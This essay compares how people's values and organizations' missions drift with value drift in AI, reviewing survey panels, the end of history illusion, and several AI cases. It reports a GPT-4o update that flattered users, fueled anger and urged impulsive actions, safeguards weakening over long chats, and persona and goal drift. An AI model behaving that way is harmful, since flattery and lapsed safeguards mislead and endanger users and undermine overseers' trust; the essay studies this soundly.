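# Human value change and institutional mission drift as analogies for value drift in AI

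## What value drift is, and why people and organizations are used as comparisons

Value drift is a lasting change in an agent's values that its earlier values did not intend and would not have endorsed. The agent can be a person, an organization or an AI system. Its values are the broad aims that it treats as important across situations and uses to rank its options. Value drift matters for AI because it affects whether overseers can stop checking a system that had the right values when its developer released it. Perhaps they can if good values tend to last, but if values tend to change, overseers have to keep checking for as long as the system runs, because a good result at release doesn't show that the values are still good later.

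Current AI systems are only a few years old, so nobody has a long record of whether one keeps its values, but such records exist for people and organizations. Survey researchers have questioned the same adults over decades, and historians can follow a charity or company from its founding documents to its latest accounts. Writers on AI have drawn comparisons with both, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues do when they warn that an AI system's goals could drift. Whether these comparisons are sound depends on what makes people and organizations change, and on whether the same causes affect AI systems.

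Even without drift, overseers have reason to keep checking a system's values. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that fixed values can fail when circumstances change. Suppose a developer trains a system to value transparency, which at the time means clearly explaining its reasoning. Later systems become able to produce clear explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer. The original definition of transparency does not distinguish honest explanations from fabricated ones, because nobody needed that distinction when the developer wrote the definition. This is not value drift, because the system's values have not changed, but overseers who had stopped checking would still miss the problem.

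### What counts as drift

A short definition by Dakara on the forum LessWrong is broader than the one above. It covers any change in a person's or an AI's values or goals over time, "often in ways that weren't originally intended". The narrower definition excludes three kinds of change that can look like drift: a new means to the same end, a changed belief about the facts, and endorsed value change, which the agent would accept by its own earlier standards, for example after learning and reflection. The invented cases below compare each of these with drift.

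| | A doctor who wants to relieve suffering | A charity that teaches adults to read | An AI tutor that aims at students' learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New means, same end | She leaves her clinic for vaccine research, where she can help more people. | It closes its classrooms and puts its lessons online. | It gives fewer answers and asks more questions, because students learn more that way. |
| Changed belief about facts | She stops prescribing a drug after a trial shows that it does harm. | It drops a reading method that failed in tests. | It stops recommending a textbook after finding errors in it. |
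| Endorsed value change | She comes to count animals' pain as well, for reasons her younger self would have accepted. | Its founders hear the case for teaching prisoners too, and widen the mission. | It begins to weigh students' wellbeing as well as their marks, as its original standards imply on reflection. |
| Value drift | She comes to care mostly about income and standing. | It comes to pick programs for their appeal to donors. | It comes to aim at keeping students on the platform. |

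An observer who sees only a person's conduct often cannot tell whether her values have changed. A doctor who moves to a laboratory may want to save more lives, or she may want a prize. Values can also change while conduct stays the same. A doctor who now works for the money will treat her patients as well as ever as long as good treatment pays, and the change in her values will show only when it no longer does.

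Endorsed value change is the hardest of these to pin down. After its values change, an agent judges the change by its new values and would approve of nearly any drift, so its approval is weak evidence. The definition instead uses the agent's earlier values as the standard. But the earlier agent knew less, so the fair test is whether its standards would accept the change given what it has learned since. Nobody can run that test exactly, though how the change came about provides some evidence. A person who reached a new view by reading and arguing, and could have stopped at any point, has a better claim to have endorsed it than one who absorbed it under pressure from a closed group.

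Value drift in organizations is usually called mission drift. An organization drifts when what it does moves away from its founding purpose, whether or not its stated purpose changes, so the stated purpose is a poor guide to whether drift has happened. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) mentions JetBlue, an American airline that described its mission as "bringing humanity back to air travel" while the public saw it as consistently mistreating its passengers. The paper's own definition of mission drift is a break that outsiders perceive between an organization's actions and its image. It argues that this shift can benefit the organization by helping it respond to changed surroundings.

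In a published reply, *Anchors Aweigh?*, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) object that this blurs drift with deliberate changes of strategy. They point out that earlier work treated drift as slow, unintended and often visible only in retrospect. That older sense is closer to value drift. They also note that many organizations pursue several missions at once, a difficulty that a better definition will not remove. When a nanotechnology start-up puts more money into research, for example, observers can disagree about whether it is drifting away from selling technology or investing in future sales. AI developers likewise want their systems to be helpful, honest and harmless, so overseers may also disagree about whether a shift in the balance among those aims is drift or a sensible change.

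### How researchers measure human values

Most of the human evidence uses a scheme from one psychologist, Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that are tied to emotion. They apply across particular actions and situations, which distinguishes them from attitudes and norms. People use values as standards for judging actions and other people, and rank them by importance, so what a person does depends on the trade-off among the relevant values. Schwartz adds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when a choice sets one cherished value against another. Between such conflicts, a value could presumably weaken a good deal without anyone noticing.

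The scheme has ten basic values in four higher-order groups. The words in brackets are short labels that people rated in one of the German surveys analyzed by Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*

- Self-transcendence, or concern for others: benevolence (willingness to help) and universalism (protection of the environment).
- Self-enhancement, or concern for one's own success and standing: achievement (success) and power (social power).
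- Openness to change: self-direction (creativity), stimulation (daringness) and hedonism (pleasure), though Schwartz counts hedonism partly under self-enhancement.
- Conservation, in the sense of keeping order and custom: security (social order), conformity (politeness) and tradition (respect for tradition).

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with self-transcendence opposite self-enhancement and openness to change opposite conservation. An action that serves one group of values tends to conflict with the opposite group. The theory also holds that everyone has all ten values to some degree, so the change to watch for is in their order. In these studies, benevolence moves down a person's ranking but does not disappear altogether. An AI system might in principle acquire an aim that is not among these values, and we could not estimate from surveys of people how often that happens.

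Researchers use questionnaires to find the order of a person's values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 value terms from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read descriptions of fictitious people, such as a woman who hopes others will recognize her achievements, and rate how similar each one is to themselves. This format is easier for children and others who find abstract terms hard. Both questionnaires rely on self-report, so a person's score can change because their values have changed or because they describe themselves differently.

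Researchers summarize change in such surveys with two statistics, and one can show change while the other shows stability. Mean-level change is the change in a group's average score over time. Rank-order stability is how far people keep their positions relative to one another, usually expressed as the correlation between their scores at two dates. A correlation of 1 means the early scores predict the later ones perfectly, and 0 means they don't help predict them.

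Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe score 2, 4 and 6 on benevolence. Ten years later Ana scores 4, Ben scores 6 and Chloe scores 2. The average is still 4, so there is no mean-level change. Yet all three have changed, and Chloe has gone from the most benevolent to the least. The correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.5. *Personality Development*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, gives the reverse case, in which three children score 20, 40 and 60 on agreeableness and later score 40, 60 and 80. Their ranks are unchanged and the correlation is 1, but each child's score has risen by 20 points.

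An overseer wants to know whether one particular system will keep its values, and a steady average across many people is little evidence of that. Rank-order stability is more relevant, though it misses changes that everyone shares. Smallenbroek and colleagues cite an Australian study that questioned adults twice, two years apart. The correlation between the two rounds was .58 for self-direction and .26 for power. These figures fall below 1 partly because people answer the same question a little differently on different days, even when nothing about them has changed.

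### How an AI system can change after its release

A language model's responses depend on its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and on its input text. A long conversation or a stored memory changes the input but not the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and replacing the model swaps in a different set.

In a long conversation or task, a model works from the exchange so far, including its own replies, so an odd reply early on can affect later ones. One result is persona drift, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines as a gradual move away from the personality the provider specified. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracked this drift in three models through their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it responds. Coding and how-to questions kept the models in their usual character, while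 emotional disclosures or pressure to reflect on how they work moved them out of it.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A user who brings up suicide might at first get the number of a hotline, as intended, but much later in the same conversation get a reply that the safeguards should have prevented. The company's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to catch risk that emerges over time.

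Many changes in a model's behavior during a conversation are not value drift, because they do not last. A new conversation starts from the same weights, without the earlier text. Researchers call it goal drift when an agent departs from its assigned goal during a long task with no change to its weights.

Stored memory can make such changes last. Some AI systems save notes from one session and load them into the next, and teams of AI agents may read and write a common store. *Agent Drift* (2026) stresses that this kind of drift needs no retraining, because agents indirectly modify themselves when what they write into shared memory comes back to them as input. Users may also find the drift pleasant and have little reason to complain. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes outputs that over time depend less on the current message and more on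 the accumulated history, while the user finds the system increasingly useful and familiar.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Developers use it before release to turn a raw model into an assistant, and they or their customers can use it again later. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much fine-tuning can change the stances a model expresses on contested topics. They asked models 550 questions at successive points in training and had another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They trained the same small Llama model separately on two popular sets of example answers. When they used a set drawn from real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, and it was already near its peak after about a tenth of the training. When they used a synthetic set of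 everyday tasks, built to teach a model to follow instructions, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed and that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

The choice between two general-purpose datasets made a sizable difference in political stance. Bhatia and colleagues call any such shift a value drift, whether or not a developer wanted it, though a stance on immigration is narrower than a value in Schwartz's sense. Still, the experiment illustrates how someone could change a model's values while trying to teach it something else.

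Replacement happens when a developer puts a different model behind the same name. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT was using. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had wanted to improve the model's default personality. The new version flattered people, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the rollout. People who relied on ChatGPT found that it behaved differently under the same name, although strictly speaking no single model had drifted, since one version had replaced another. Organizations can change similarly when founders leave and their successors want something else.

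### Three questions, and what an analogy must share

The GPT-4o episode was short because people outside the model noticed the change and undid it. Overseers who stop checking give up that protection. Whether they can safely stop depends on three questions. Is drift likely? Can the agent detect it from the inside? Can the agent prevent it from the inside? "From the inside" means using only the agent's own judgment, memory and resources.

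The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. A man may see that ambition is making him less kind and still fail to stop it. An agent with good defenses against drift may never use them because it expects its values to stay the same. Psychologists have reported this expectation in people and call it the end of history illusion. But if drift were rare enough, the questions about detecting and preventing it would matter much less.

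Evidence about people and organizations is relevant to these questions only where the cause of their drift also operates in an AI system. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three sources of adult value change that Schwartz has suggested: events in society such as war or economic crisis, physical decline with age, and life events such as marriage, parenthood or retirement. A model has no aging body, so if people come to value security more because they grow frail, that is not evidence about models, even if some model's answers changed in the same way over time. War and crisis are less clear-cut, because they change the circumstances in which a person has to act, and an AI system's circumstances change too.

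Organizations may be a closer match than people. Grimes and colleagues trace inconsistent conduct to the many shifting values in and around an organization, and an AI system that serves millions of users on behalf of a developer with several aims is in a somewhat similar position. But Varendh-Mansson and colleagues argue that this variety can protect an organization with several missions from drift, because each mission has a group of people who will defend it. So even when AI systems and organizations share a cause, researchers have to check whether it increases or reduces drift.

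An AI system may drift even if it doesn't share the causes of drift in people and organizations, because it may have causes of its own. For example, developers routinely retrain AI models overnight on large files of example answers, which nobody can do with an adult human.

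## Long-term surveys of how adult values change

Adults' values change over the years. The best evidence comes from panel studies, which ask the same people the same questions several times. Three panels, two German and one Dutch, have recorded adults' values for more than a decade. On average, the changes are slow and fairly small, and they tend to go in the same direction. Individuals change more than the averages do, but it is hard to say how much more because a questionnaire measures one person's values imprecisely.

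### Average change in Germany and the Netherlands

One of the German panels began in 1985 with a survey of children and teenagers about living under the threat of nuclear war. The Berlin authorities had barred the researchers from sampling in schools, so they asked teachers and campaigners to hand out the questionnaires. Those who kept answering were mostly well-educated supporters of the peace movement. Smallenbroek and colleagues analyzed the values of 242 of them between 1999 and 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. The other panel represents the general population. From it the researchers took 7,833 people with similar birth years, who were on average 21 in 1990 and 45 in 2016. (The paper's abstract gives samples of 1,209 and 19,566. The larger number counts sets of answers rather than people, and the smaller one probably does too.)

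The table shows how much each group's average changed, in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores differed at the start of the period.

| Values | Activists, ages 28 to 46 | General population, ages 21 to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.15 | −0.5 with higher education, −0.7 without |
| Openness to change | about 0, after a dip in their thirties | −0.7 |
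| Conservation | +0.4 | +0.6 |

A rise of 0.6 standard deviations means that the average person at 45 scored higher than about 73% of the group had at 21. This may not reflect a large change in outlook, because the general-population panel did not use Schwartz's questionnaire. It measured conservation with two questions about the importance of having a happy partnership and having children, which unsurprisingly matter more to people at 45 than at 21. The activists rated social order, politeness and respect for tradition, so their rise of 0.4 is better evidence of a change in values, and an unexpected one among peace campaigners. The 26-year record also partly combines answers from different people, since 78% of the general-population sample answered either only up to 2008 or only from 2010 onwards.

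The Dutch evidence comes from one panel that two teams analyzed differently. Ingmar Leijen, Hester van Herk and Anat Bardi's *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* covers only the 1,599 people who answered all seven rounds between 2008 and 2020. Average values changed most among the Millennials, who were 16 to 28 at the start. Benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security became more important to them, while stimulation and power became less important. But the sample included only 106 Millennials, and the whole sample is about a quarter of those who answered in 2008. People who stay with a survey for twelve years may well lead steadier lives than those who drop out.

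Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, reduced that problem by including people who had answered only some rounds, for a total sample of 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. Universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or 0.23 over the study's eleven years, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015 a year, or about 0.17 in total. Hedonism rose slightly, and benevolence, conformity and self-direction did not change on average. The details differ from the German ones, but in both countries adults came to care somewhat more about people in general and less about their own success.

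### How far individual people move

Rank-order correlations, the better guide to a single case, look low. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues), an Australian study that Smallenbroek and colleagues cite, reports two-year correlations of .26 to .58 among 135 adults. In the Dutch panel, the average correlation across nine values was .53 between neighboring rounds and .44 over the full twelve years.

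A low correlation is not all real change, however. Suppose that each score is the person's true value plus a random error, and that the errors at the two dates have nothing to do with each other. The errors then widen the spread of scores without making early and late scores any more alike, and this pulls the correlation down. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the spread that comes from true differences between people, and the standard correction uses it as follows:

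true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability at the first date × reliability at the second date)

With an observed correlation of 0.52 and a reliability of 0.70 at both dates, the true correlation is 0.52 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.74. Measurement error accounts for almost half of the gap between 0.52 and a perfect correlation of 1.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed reliability. Researchers often estimate reliability by repeating a questionnaire after a few weeks, when real values should hardly have changed. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average correlation of 0.75 over six weeks, while Bardi and colleagues cite about 0.90 over a month. Corrected for measurement error, an observed correlation of 0.52 becomes 0.69 with the lower figure and 0.58 with the higher.

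The Dutch panel data allow a check that does not need a reliability figure. The correlation was .53 between neighboring rounds, which were on average two years apart, and .44 over twelve years. If people's real values were changing fast, it should have fallen far more over the longer gap. If noise lowers every correlation by the same factor and real change happens at a constant rate, the two figures imply a true correlation of about 0.80 over twelve years. Dividing .44 by a reliability of 0.70 gives 0.63 instead. The lower estimate counts temporary swings in a person's values as change, while the higher one mostly excludes them. Bardi and Goodwin treat short-term shifts as value change in *Dual Route to value change*. But value drift is lasting by definition, so 0.80 is probably the better guide to it.

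If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a true correlation between 0.63 and 0.80 means that someone who starts in the upper half on a value has a 72% to 80% chance of being in the upper half twelve years later. Some of those who drop to the lower half will have changed for reasons that their earlier selves would have accepted, so the rate of value drift proper must be lower than the rate of change. None of these surveys included questions about this, so the size of the difference is unknown.

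People also differ widely in how much their values change. Leijen and colleagues compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was .70, but for a quarter of people it was below .47, and the lowest was −.97, an almost complete reversal. Careless answers probably explain some of the extreme cases.

Other panels suggest that the lowest figures may understate how stable values are. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found an average correlation of .55 across 20 narrowly defined values. The lowest correlation was .42, so the .26 at the bottom of the range for Bardi's 135 people looks like an underestimate. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, a nine-year study of adults who averaged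 45 at the start, reports correlations of only .13 to .23. If those reflected only real change, people's original ranking relative to one another would have almost disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of .44 over twelve years in the Dutch panel. A noisier questionnaire seems a more likely explanation.

Lake and colleagues also found that people tend to hold on best to the values they care about most. For power over resources, the correlation was .92 around the 80th percentile of importance and .25 around the 20th. Most of the 20 values followed this pattern, which would be encouraging for anyone who hopes that a strongly held good value will last, but benevolence was an exception. For caring about others, the correlation was .50 at both points. Lake and colleagues suggest that social pressure makes people act benevolently whether or not they care much about benevolence,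 so acting on the value does less to strengthen it.

### Why a single survey cannot isolate the effect of age

The common belief that people grow more conservative with age rests largely on surveys that compare people of different ages at one time. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi et al., 2025) analyzed answers from 80,814 people who took an online *TIME* magazine quiz that matched their values to a Star Wars character. Older respondents cared more about security, conformity and tradition, and less about achievement and pleasure. The differences were modest. A model that used all 20 answers from each of two randomly chosen people picked out the older one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

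Such a difference could come from ageing or from birth cohort, meaning the experiences that people of one generation share. A single survey cannot separate the two effects, because a 60-year-old and a 30-year-old differ in both age and birth year. Gvirtz and colleagues give the example of people who came of age in the 1980s and may have kept that decade's regard for self-interest.

Leijen and colleagues followed each Dutch generation for twelve years, and hedonism did not fall in any of them. Younger generations valued pleasure much more than older ones, so a single survey would make hedonism appear to decline with age.

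Panels do not fully solve this problem, because time passes as their members age, so a change may be an effect of the period, such as a recession that affects everyone at once. A person's age is the current year minus the year of birth, so researchers cannot separate the effects of age, period and generation without extra assumptions. The two Dutch analyses made different assumptions. Leijen and colleagues attributed most of the differences between age groups to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu, using the same panel, attributed most of them to age. Smallenbroek and Stanciu also found that universalism was lower when unemployment was high, so at least some of the change reflects the period rather than age.

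### Why adults' values change

The most direct evidence about why adults' values change concerns life events, and the findings conflict. Bardi and colleagues asked the 135 Australians in their study which of 33 events had happened to them between the two rounds. Each event had a disruption score, from 20 for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with higher total scores had changed their values more, with a correlation of .25, and age predicted change only weakly once the researchers controlled for events. Among people with fewer events, the correlations between values measured two years apart were higher, at .36 to .68.

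The points did not predict which way a person would change. People who had been through more had shifted further on tradition, for example, but some had become more traditional and others less. Bardi and colleagues speculate that a shock may drive one person towards religion and another away from it. But *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* found no link between life events and changes in values. Its correlations were so low that a real but weak link would be hard to detect, so the Australian result may still be right. Even in the Australian study, events explained only about 6% of the differences in how much people changed.

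The evidence that physical ageing changes values is weaker. Schwartz expected hedonism to matter less in old age because the senses dull, but neither Dutch analysis found such a decline within individuals. Smallenbroek and Stanciu favor a social explanation, in which people take on values that suit the roles they invest in, such as partner or parent. They found that younger adults came to value benevolence and conformity more around the ages when Dutch people usually start families. This offers some support for their explanation, but they did not compare people who had children with people who did not.

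Events in society can change many people's values at once, but the change may not last. Bardi and colleagues mention a study in which security values were higher after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and later returned to their earlier level.

A change in one value, whatever its cause, seldom happens alone and can alter a person's whole ranking of values. In samples of German-speaking teenagers, British students and Australian adults, Bardi and colleagues found that when a value rose, its neighbors on Schwartz's circle tended to rise too, while the opposite values tended to fall. They explain this by the conflicts that would otherwise follow. For example, an employee who has come to care more about both obedience and independence will feel torn whenever her boss asks for something objectionable, and if this happens often enough, she is likely to give up one of them.

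Social surroundings are harder to study because people choose them. If police officers care unusually about order, the job may have changed them, or they may have joined because they already cared. In *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions* (2014), Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues followed police recruits, psychology and business students, and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new lives near the start. Values moved further towards the new setting mainly among the migrants, whose lives had changed the most. Much of the apparent influence of a job or university course is therefore probably selection.

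### The Bennington women

The longest-running evidence on how surroundings affect people concerns political attitudes, which are narrower than values. In 1935 the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb began surveying students at Bennington College, a new women's college in Vermont. Most students came from wealthy, conservative families, but their teachers were largely liberal. In a straw poll before the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students backed the Republican, Alf Landon, compared with 15% of third- and fourth-year students.

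Differences between classes in one year could reflect who enrolled, but Newcomb also questioned the same students as they moved through the college. They had arrived with their parents' politics, and many became more liberal. The women who changed most tended to be involved in college life and admired by their classmates. Those who stayed conservative were more often isolated or kept closer ties to their families.

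Newcomb followed up with graduates around 1960 and found that most had kept their liberal views, although many women of their class and income were Republicans. About 60% had preferred John F. Kennedy to Richard Nixon. Their marriages and friendships seemed to influence whether they stayed liberal. Women who had stayed liberal had mostly married men and made friends who shared their views, while those who had returned to conservatism more often had conservative husbands.

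In 1984, Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb interviewed several hundred of the surviving women by telephone, about half a century after the first survey. *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991) reports the results. Nearly three-quarters of the women preferred the Democrat, Walter Mondale, to Ronald Reagan, a much larger share than among other women their age.

The Bennington data fit the usual interpretation, that views last when people choose surroundings that support them, but cannot prove it. A woman with firm liberal convictions would be likely both to keep them and to marry a liberal, even if her husband had no influence on her. Measuring views by party politics may also overstate how well views last in general, since Henry and Sears (2009) describe party identification as among the most stable attitudes in long-running surveys. The follow-ups do show that a change of outlook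 at around twenty, in a new environment and against family influence, can last a lifetime.

### Whether values settle in early adulthood

The impressionable-years hypothesis holds that people's attitudes change easily in late adolescence and early adulthood and much less afterwards. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin tested it against the idea that people become gradually more resistant to change throughout life. They used American election panels from between 1956 and 1980, and estimated measurement error separately to avoid mistaking it for change. Their results supported the view that susceptibility drops sharply after early adulthood and then stays low for a long time.

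In the panels, value change slows more gradually, and the slowing continues into the thirties. In the German general population, the correlation between people's conservation scores at 21 and 23 was .46, while the correlation between their scores at 42 and 46 was .72. The other three groups of values also became more stable, even though the later interval was twice as long. Average scores changed most between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties. In the Dutch panel, the correlation over twelve years was .34 among Millennials and .47 among Baby Boomers.

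There are exceptions at both ends of adulthood. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* quotes Michele Vecchione and colleagues, who followed young adults for eight years and reported "substantial stability" in their values. Among the German activists, stability fell with age on two of the four groups of values. Their correlation for self-transcendence dropped from .69 in their early thirties to .48 in their forties. The values of the oldest Dutch generation were also somewhat less stable, at .40, than those of the Baby Boomers, though Leijen and colleagues note that failing memory or comprehension may have made some answers less reliable.

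A strict version of the hypothesis, in which values are fixed after early adulthood, is therefore wrong. When a group's average changes after age thirty, it typically changes by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations per decade. Some of this change slows with age. Younger Dutch adults came to value stimulation and achievement less, but among older adults the decline had levelled off. Other changes did not slow. Older adults were coming to value benevolence and conformity less, even though younger adults were coming to value them more, and the importance of universalism was rising about as fast at 59 as at 39.

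## Studies of how well people predict their own change

Adults' values keep changing after thirty, but people who do not expect this have little reason to guard against it. In most Western samples psychologists have surveyed, people expect less change in the next ten years than they recall from the last ten, a pattern called the end of history illusion.

The name implies that people are mistaken, but the pattern alone doesn't establish that. The same pattern could appear if people predicted their future change correctly but exaggerated how much they had already changed. To test the predictions, researchers have to record them and later compare them with how people actually changed. Researchers who did this found fairly good evidence that young and middle-aged adults expect to improve more than they do. The evidence that people underestimate the total amount they will change is weaker than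 the original study suggested.

### The original experiments

For *The End of History Illusion* (*Science*, 2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson recruited most of their participants through the website of a French television show about happiness. About four in five were women, and their ages ran from 18 to 68. In the first study, 7,519 people filled in a short questionnaire about their current personality. The researchers then split them at random into two groups. "Reporters" filled in the questionnaire again as they would have done ten years earlier, and "predictors" as they thought they would ten years later. For each trait, the researchers took the absolute difference between a person's two answers, then averaged the results.

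They compared the predictors of each age with reporters who were ten years older. For example, 18-year-old predictors estimated how much they would change between 18 and 28, and 28-year-old reporters recalled how much they had changed between those ages. If both groups are accurate, and today's 18-year-olds will change about as much as today's 28-year-olds did, their average answers should match. But predictors expected less change than the older reporters recalled, by a similar margin at every age. A smaller study had 613 people do both tasks and found the same gap, so the gap was not caused by the two groups understanding the questions differently.

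The researchers repeated the experiment with 2,717 people and ten values from Schwartz's scheme, such as success and security. The gap was larger for values than for personality, at 0.46 compared with 0.14 on the paper's standardized measure. It narrowed with age but was still 0.34 between predictors aged 50 and over and reporters aged 60 and over.

A third study asked 7,130 people about their favorite type of music, vacation, food and hobby, and the name of their best friend. Reporters said whether each had been different ten years earlier, and predictors said whether each would be different in ten years. The researchers chose these questions because people seldom forget who their best friend was a decade ago, though they may misjudge how much they valued honesty then. Predictors again expected less change than reporters recalled, with a gap of 0.19.

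In the last study, which tested for practical consequences, 170 people recruited online said what they would pay for a concert ticket. Those asked about seeing their current favorite band in ten years offered $129 on average. Those asked about seeing their favorite band from ten years earlier in the coming week offered $80. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay for future chances to enjoy what they like now.

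In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Jarrett (2013) objected that this comparison was unfair because people know what became of their old favorites. The band may have made poor albums since, or they may have already seen it several times. Still, a band may split up within ten years, so a ticket for a concert that far away ought to be worth less than one for next week. It is at least odd that people offered more for it, though none of them had to pay.

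### Whether memory or prediction is at fault

The gap between reporters and predictors could arise because reporters remember too much change, predictors expect too little, or both. To find out which, Quoidbach and colleagues used the Midlife in the United States survey (MIDUS), which had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. MIDUS used a different questionnaire, so they could not compare the scores directly. Instead, they calculated intraclass correlations, which measure how closely two sets of answers agree. A higher correlation means less change, and a correlation of 1 means the answers are identical.

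| Comparison | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Actual: the panel's answers at two dates | 0.52 |
| Recalled: reporters' current answers and their memory of ten years earlier | 0.51 |
| Predicted: predictors' current answers and their forecast for ten years later | 0.65 |

People recalled almost the same amount of change as had actually occurred, but predicted less. The researchers concluded that people's memories were fairly accurate and that the error came at least partly from their predictions.

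The paper includes this check only for personality, not for values, where the gap was largest. Participants in the values study who reported on their past may therefore have exaggerated how much their values had changed.

Measurement error makes the comparison less secure, even for personality. The panel members gave their two sets of answers years apart, so measurement error made the two agree less. Reporters and predictors gave both sets in one sitting, with the first still fresh in their minds. If the panel's questionnaire had a reliability of 0.80, the usual correction for such error would put the true figure for actual change at 0.52 ÷ 0.80, or 0.65, which is exactly what the predictors expected. The predictors would then have been right, and the reporters would have exaggerated. With a reliability of 0.90, the figure would be 0.58, and the two groups would have erred by equal amounts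 in opposite directions.

### Why "no change" can be the right prediction

The main objection to the original experiments is that a person can expect to change a great deal without knowing in which direction. In Jarrett's example, someone might become either shyer or more outgoing, so her best prediction is her current extraversion score.

Suppose that a woman rates the importance of tradition at 4, and that in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 2 or 6. If she predicts 4, she will be wrong by two points. If she predicts 6, she will be exactly right half the time and wrong by four points the other half. A prediction of 4 is the average of the possibilities and the safer guess. Two different quantities are involved here, where *X* is the change in her rating:

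- the size of her expected change: |E(*X*)| = |½ × (+2) + ½ × (−2)| = 0
- the expected size of her change: E|*X*| = ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2

A person's best guess about how she will change is an average of the possible changes, in which rises and falls can cancel out. When someone accurately remembers how she has changed, the researchers count the size of the change whichever way it went. Suppose a hundred women predict their change over the next ten years, a hundred others look back ten years later, and each woman's score is equally likely to rise or fall by 2 points. The predictors would average 0 and the reporters 2, so the experiment would find a large illusion although nobody had made a mistake.

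The objection also weakens the comparison with the panel. A good forecast leaves out unpredictable changes, so it should resemble the present more closely than the actual future does.

Studies of preferences have a similar problem. Berreby, writing on the website Big Think, reported an argument by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg that people can, without contradicting themselves, predict no change on each of five specific questions and still expect to change in general. For example, if each of a man's five favorites has a 30% chance of changing, "the same" is the best answer to each question. Yet he should expect one or two of them to change, and the chance that all five stay the same is 17%.

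Quoidbach and colleagues had collected graded answers, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", but reduced them to two categories for simplicity. With the graded answers, which let people express some doubt, the gap was 0.06 instead of 0.19. Much of the published gap in preferences therefore seems to come from the scoring.

The researchers had anticipated part of the objection for personality. In a follow-up, they asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" over the last ten years, and how much they would change over the next ten. Answering doesn't require guessing a direction, so the woman in the example could say "quite a lot" without knowing whether tradition would matter more or less to her. People still expected less change than those ten years older remembered.

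This is the paper's best reply to the objection, but it is incomplete. Some people may have answered by picturing a single likely future self and comparing it with the present, which would again leave out the unpredictable part of the change. The follow-up was also not about values, and it did not measure actual change, so the gap could still come from exaggerated memories.

*Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (Guo and Spina, 2019) asked 82 British students directly how much their values had changed over the last ten years or would change over the next ten, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.10 for the past and 3.83 for the future, so the pattern holds for values even when people don't have to guess the direction of change. But the students were 22 on average, which means they were looking back to when they were about 12, and they may well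 have been right that they would change less in the next ten years.

### Following the same people from prediction to outcome

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed the same people over time, so it could measure change without relying on memory. The researchers surveyed 155 American college students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. In the first round, participants described themselves and predicted their answers in the second. In the second, they described themselves again and tried to recall their earlier answers. The researchers could then compare each person's predicted, actual and remembered change.

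Both groups rated their personality and the importance of ten values. The graduating students also took a ten-question general-knowledge quiz in each round, to provide a measure that did not depend on how they described themselves.

Across all the measures, participants predicted much less change than occurred, a difference of 0.72 standard deviations (d = −0.72). They also remembered less change than had occurred (d = −0.51). The original illusion, in which people predict less change than they recall, also appeared but was much smaller (d = −0.18). Results varied a good deal between measures, and a ten-item personality questionnaire did not show the general pattern.

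On this evidence, people underestimate both past and future change, which contradicts Quoidbach and colleagues' conclusion that people remember past change about right. However, random error makes change look larger than it is. On the quiz, someone who has an even chance of answering each question correctly will score about 5 out of 10, but her scores on two quizzes will differ by 1.8 points on average through luck alone. If she predicted no change, she would be right, but her prediction would count as an underestimate in the study. Questionnaires have the same problem to a lesser degree. On the five-item personality measure, answers given two weeks apart correlated at about 0.80. Over four months or a year, real change may be so small that random error makes up much of the measured change.

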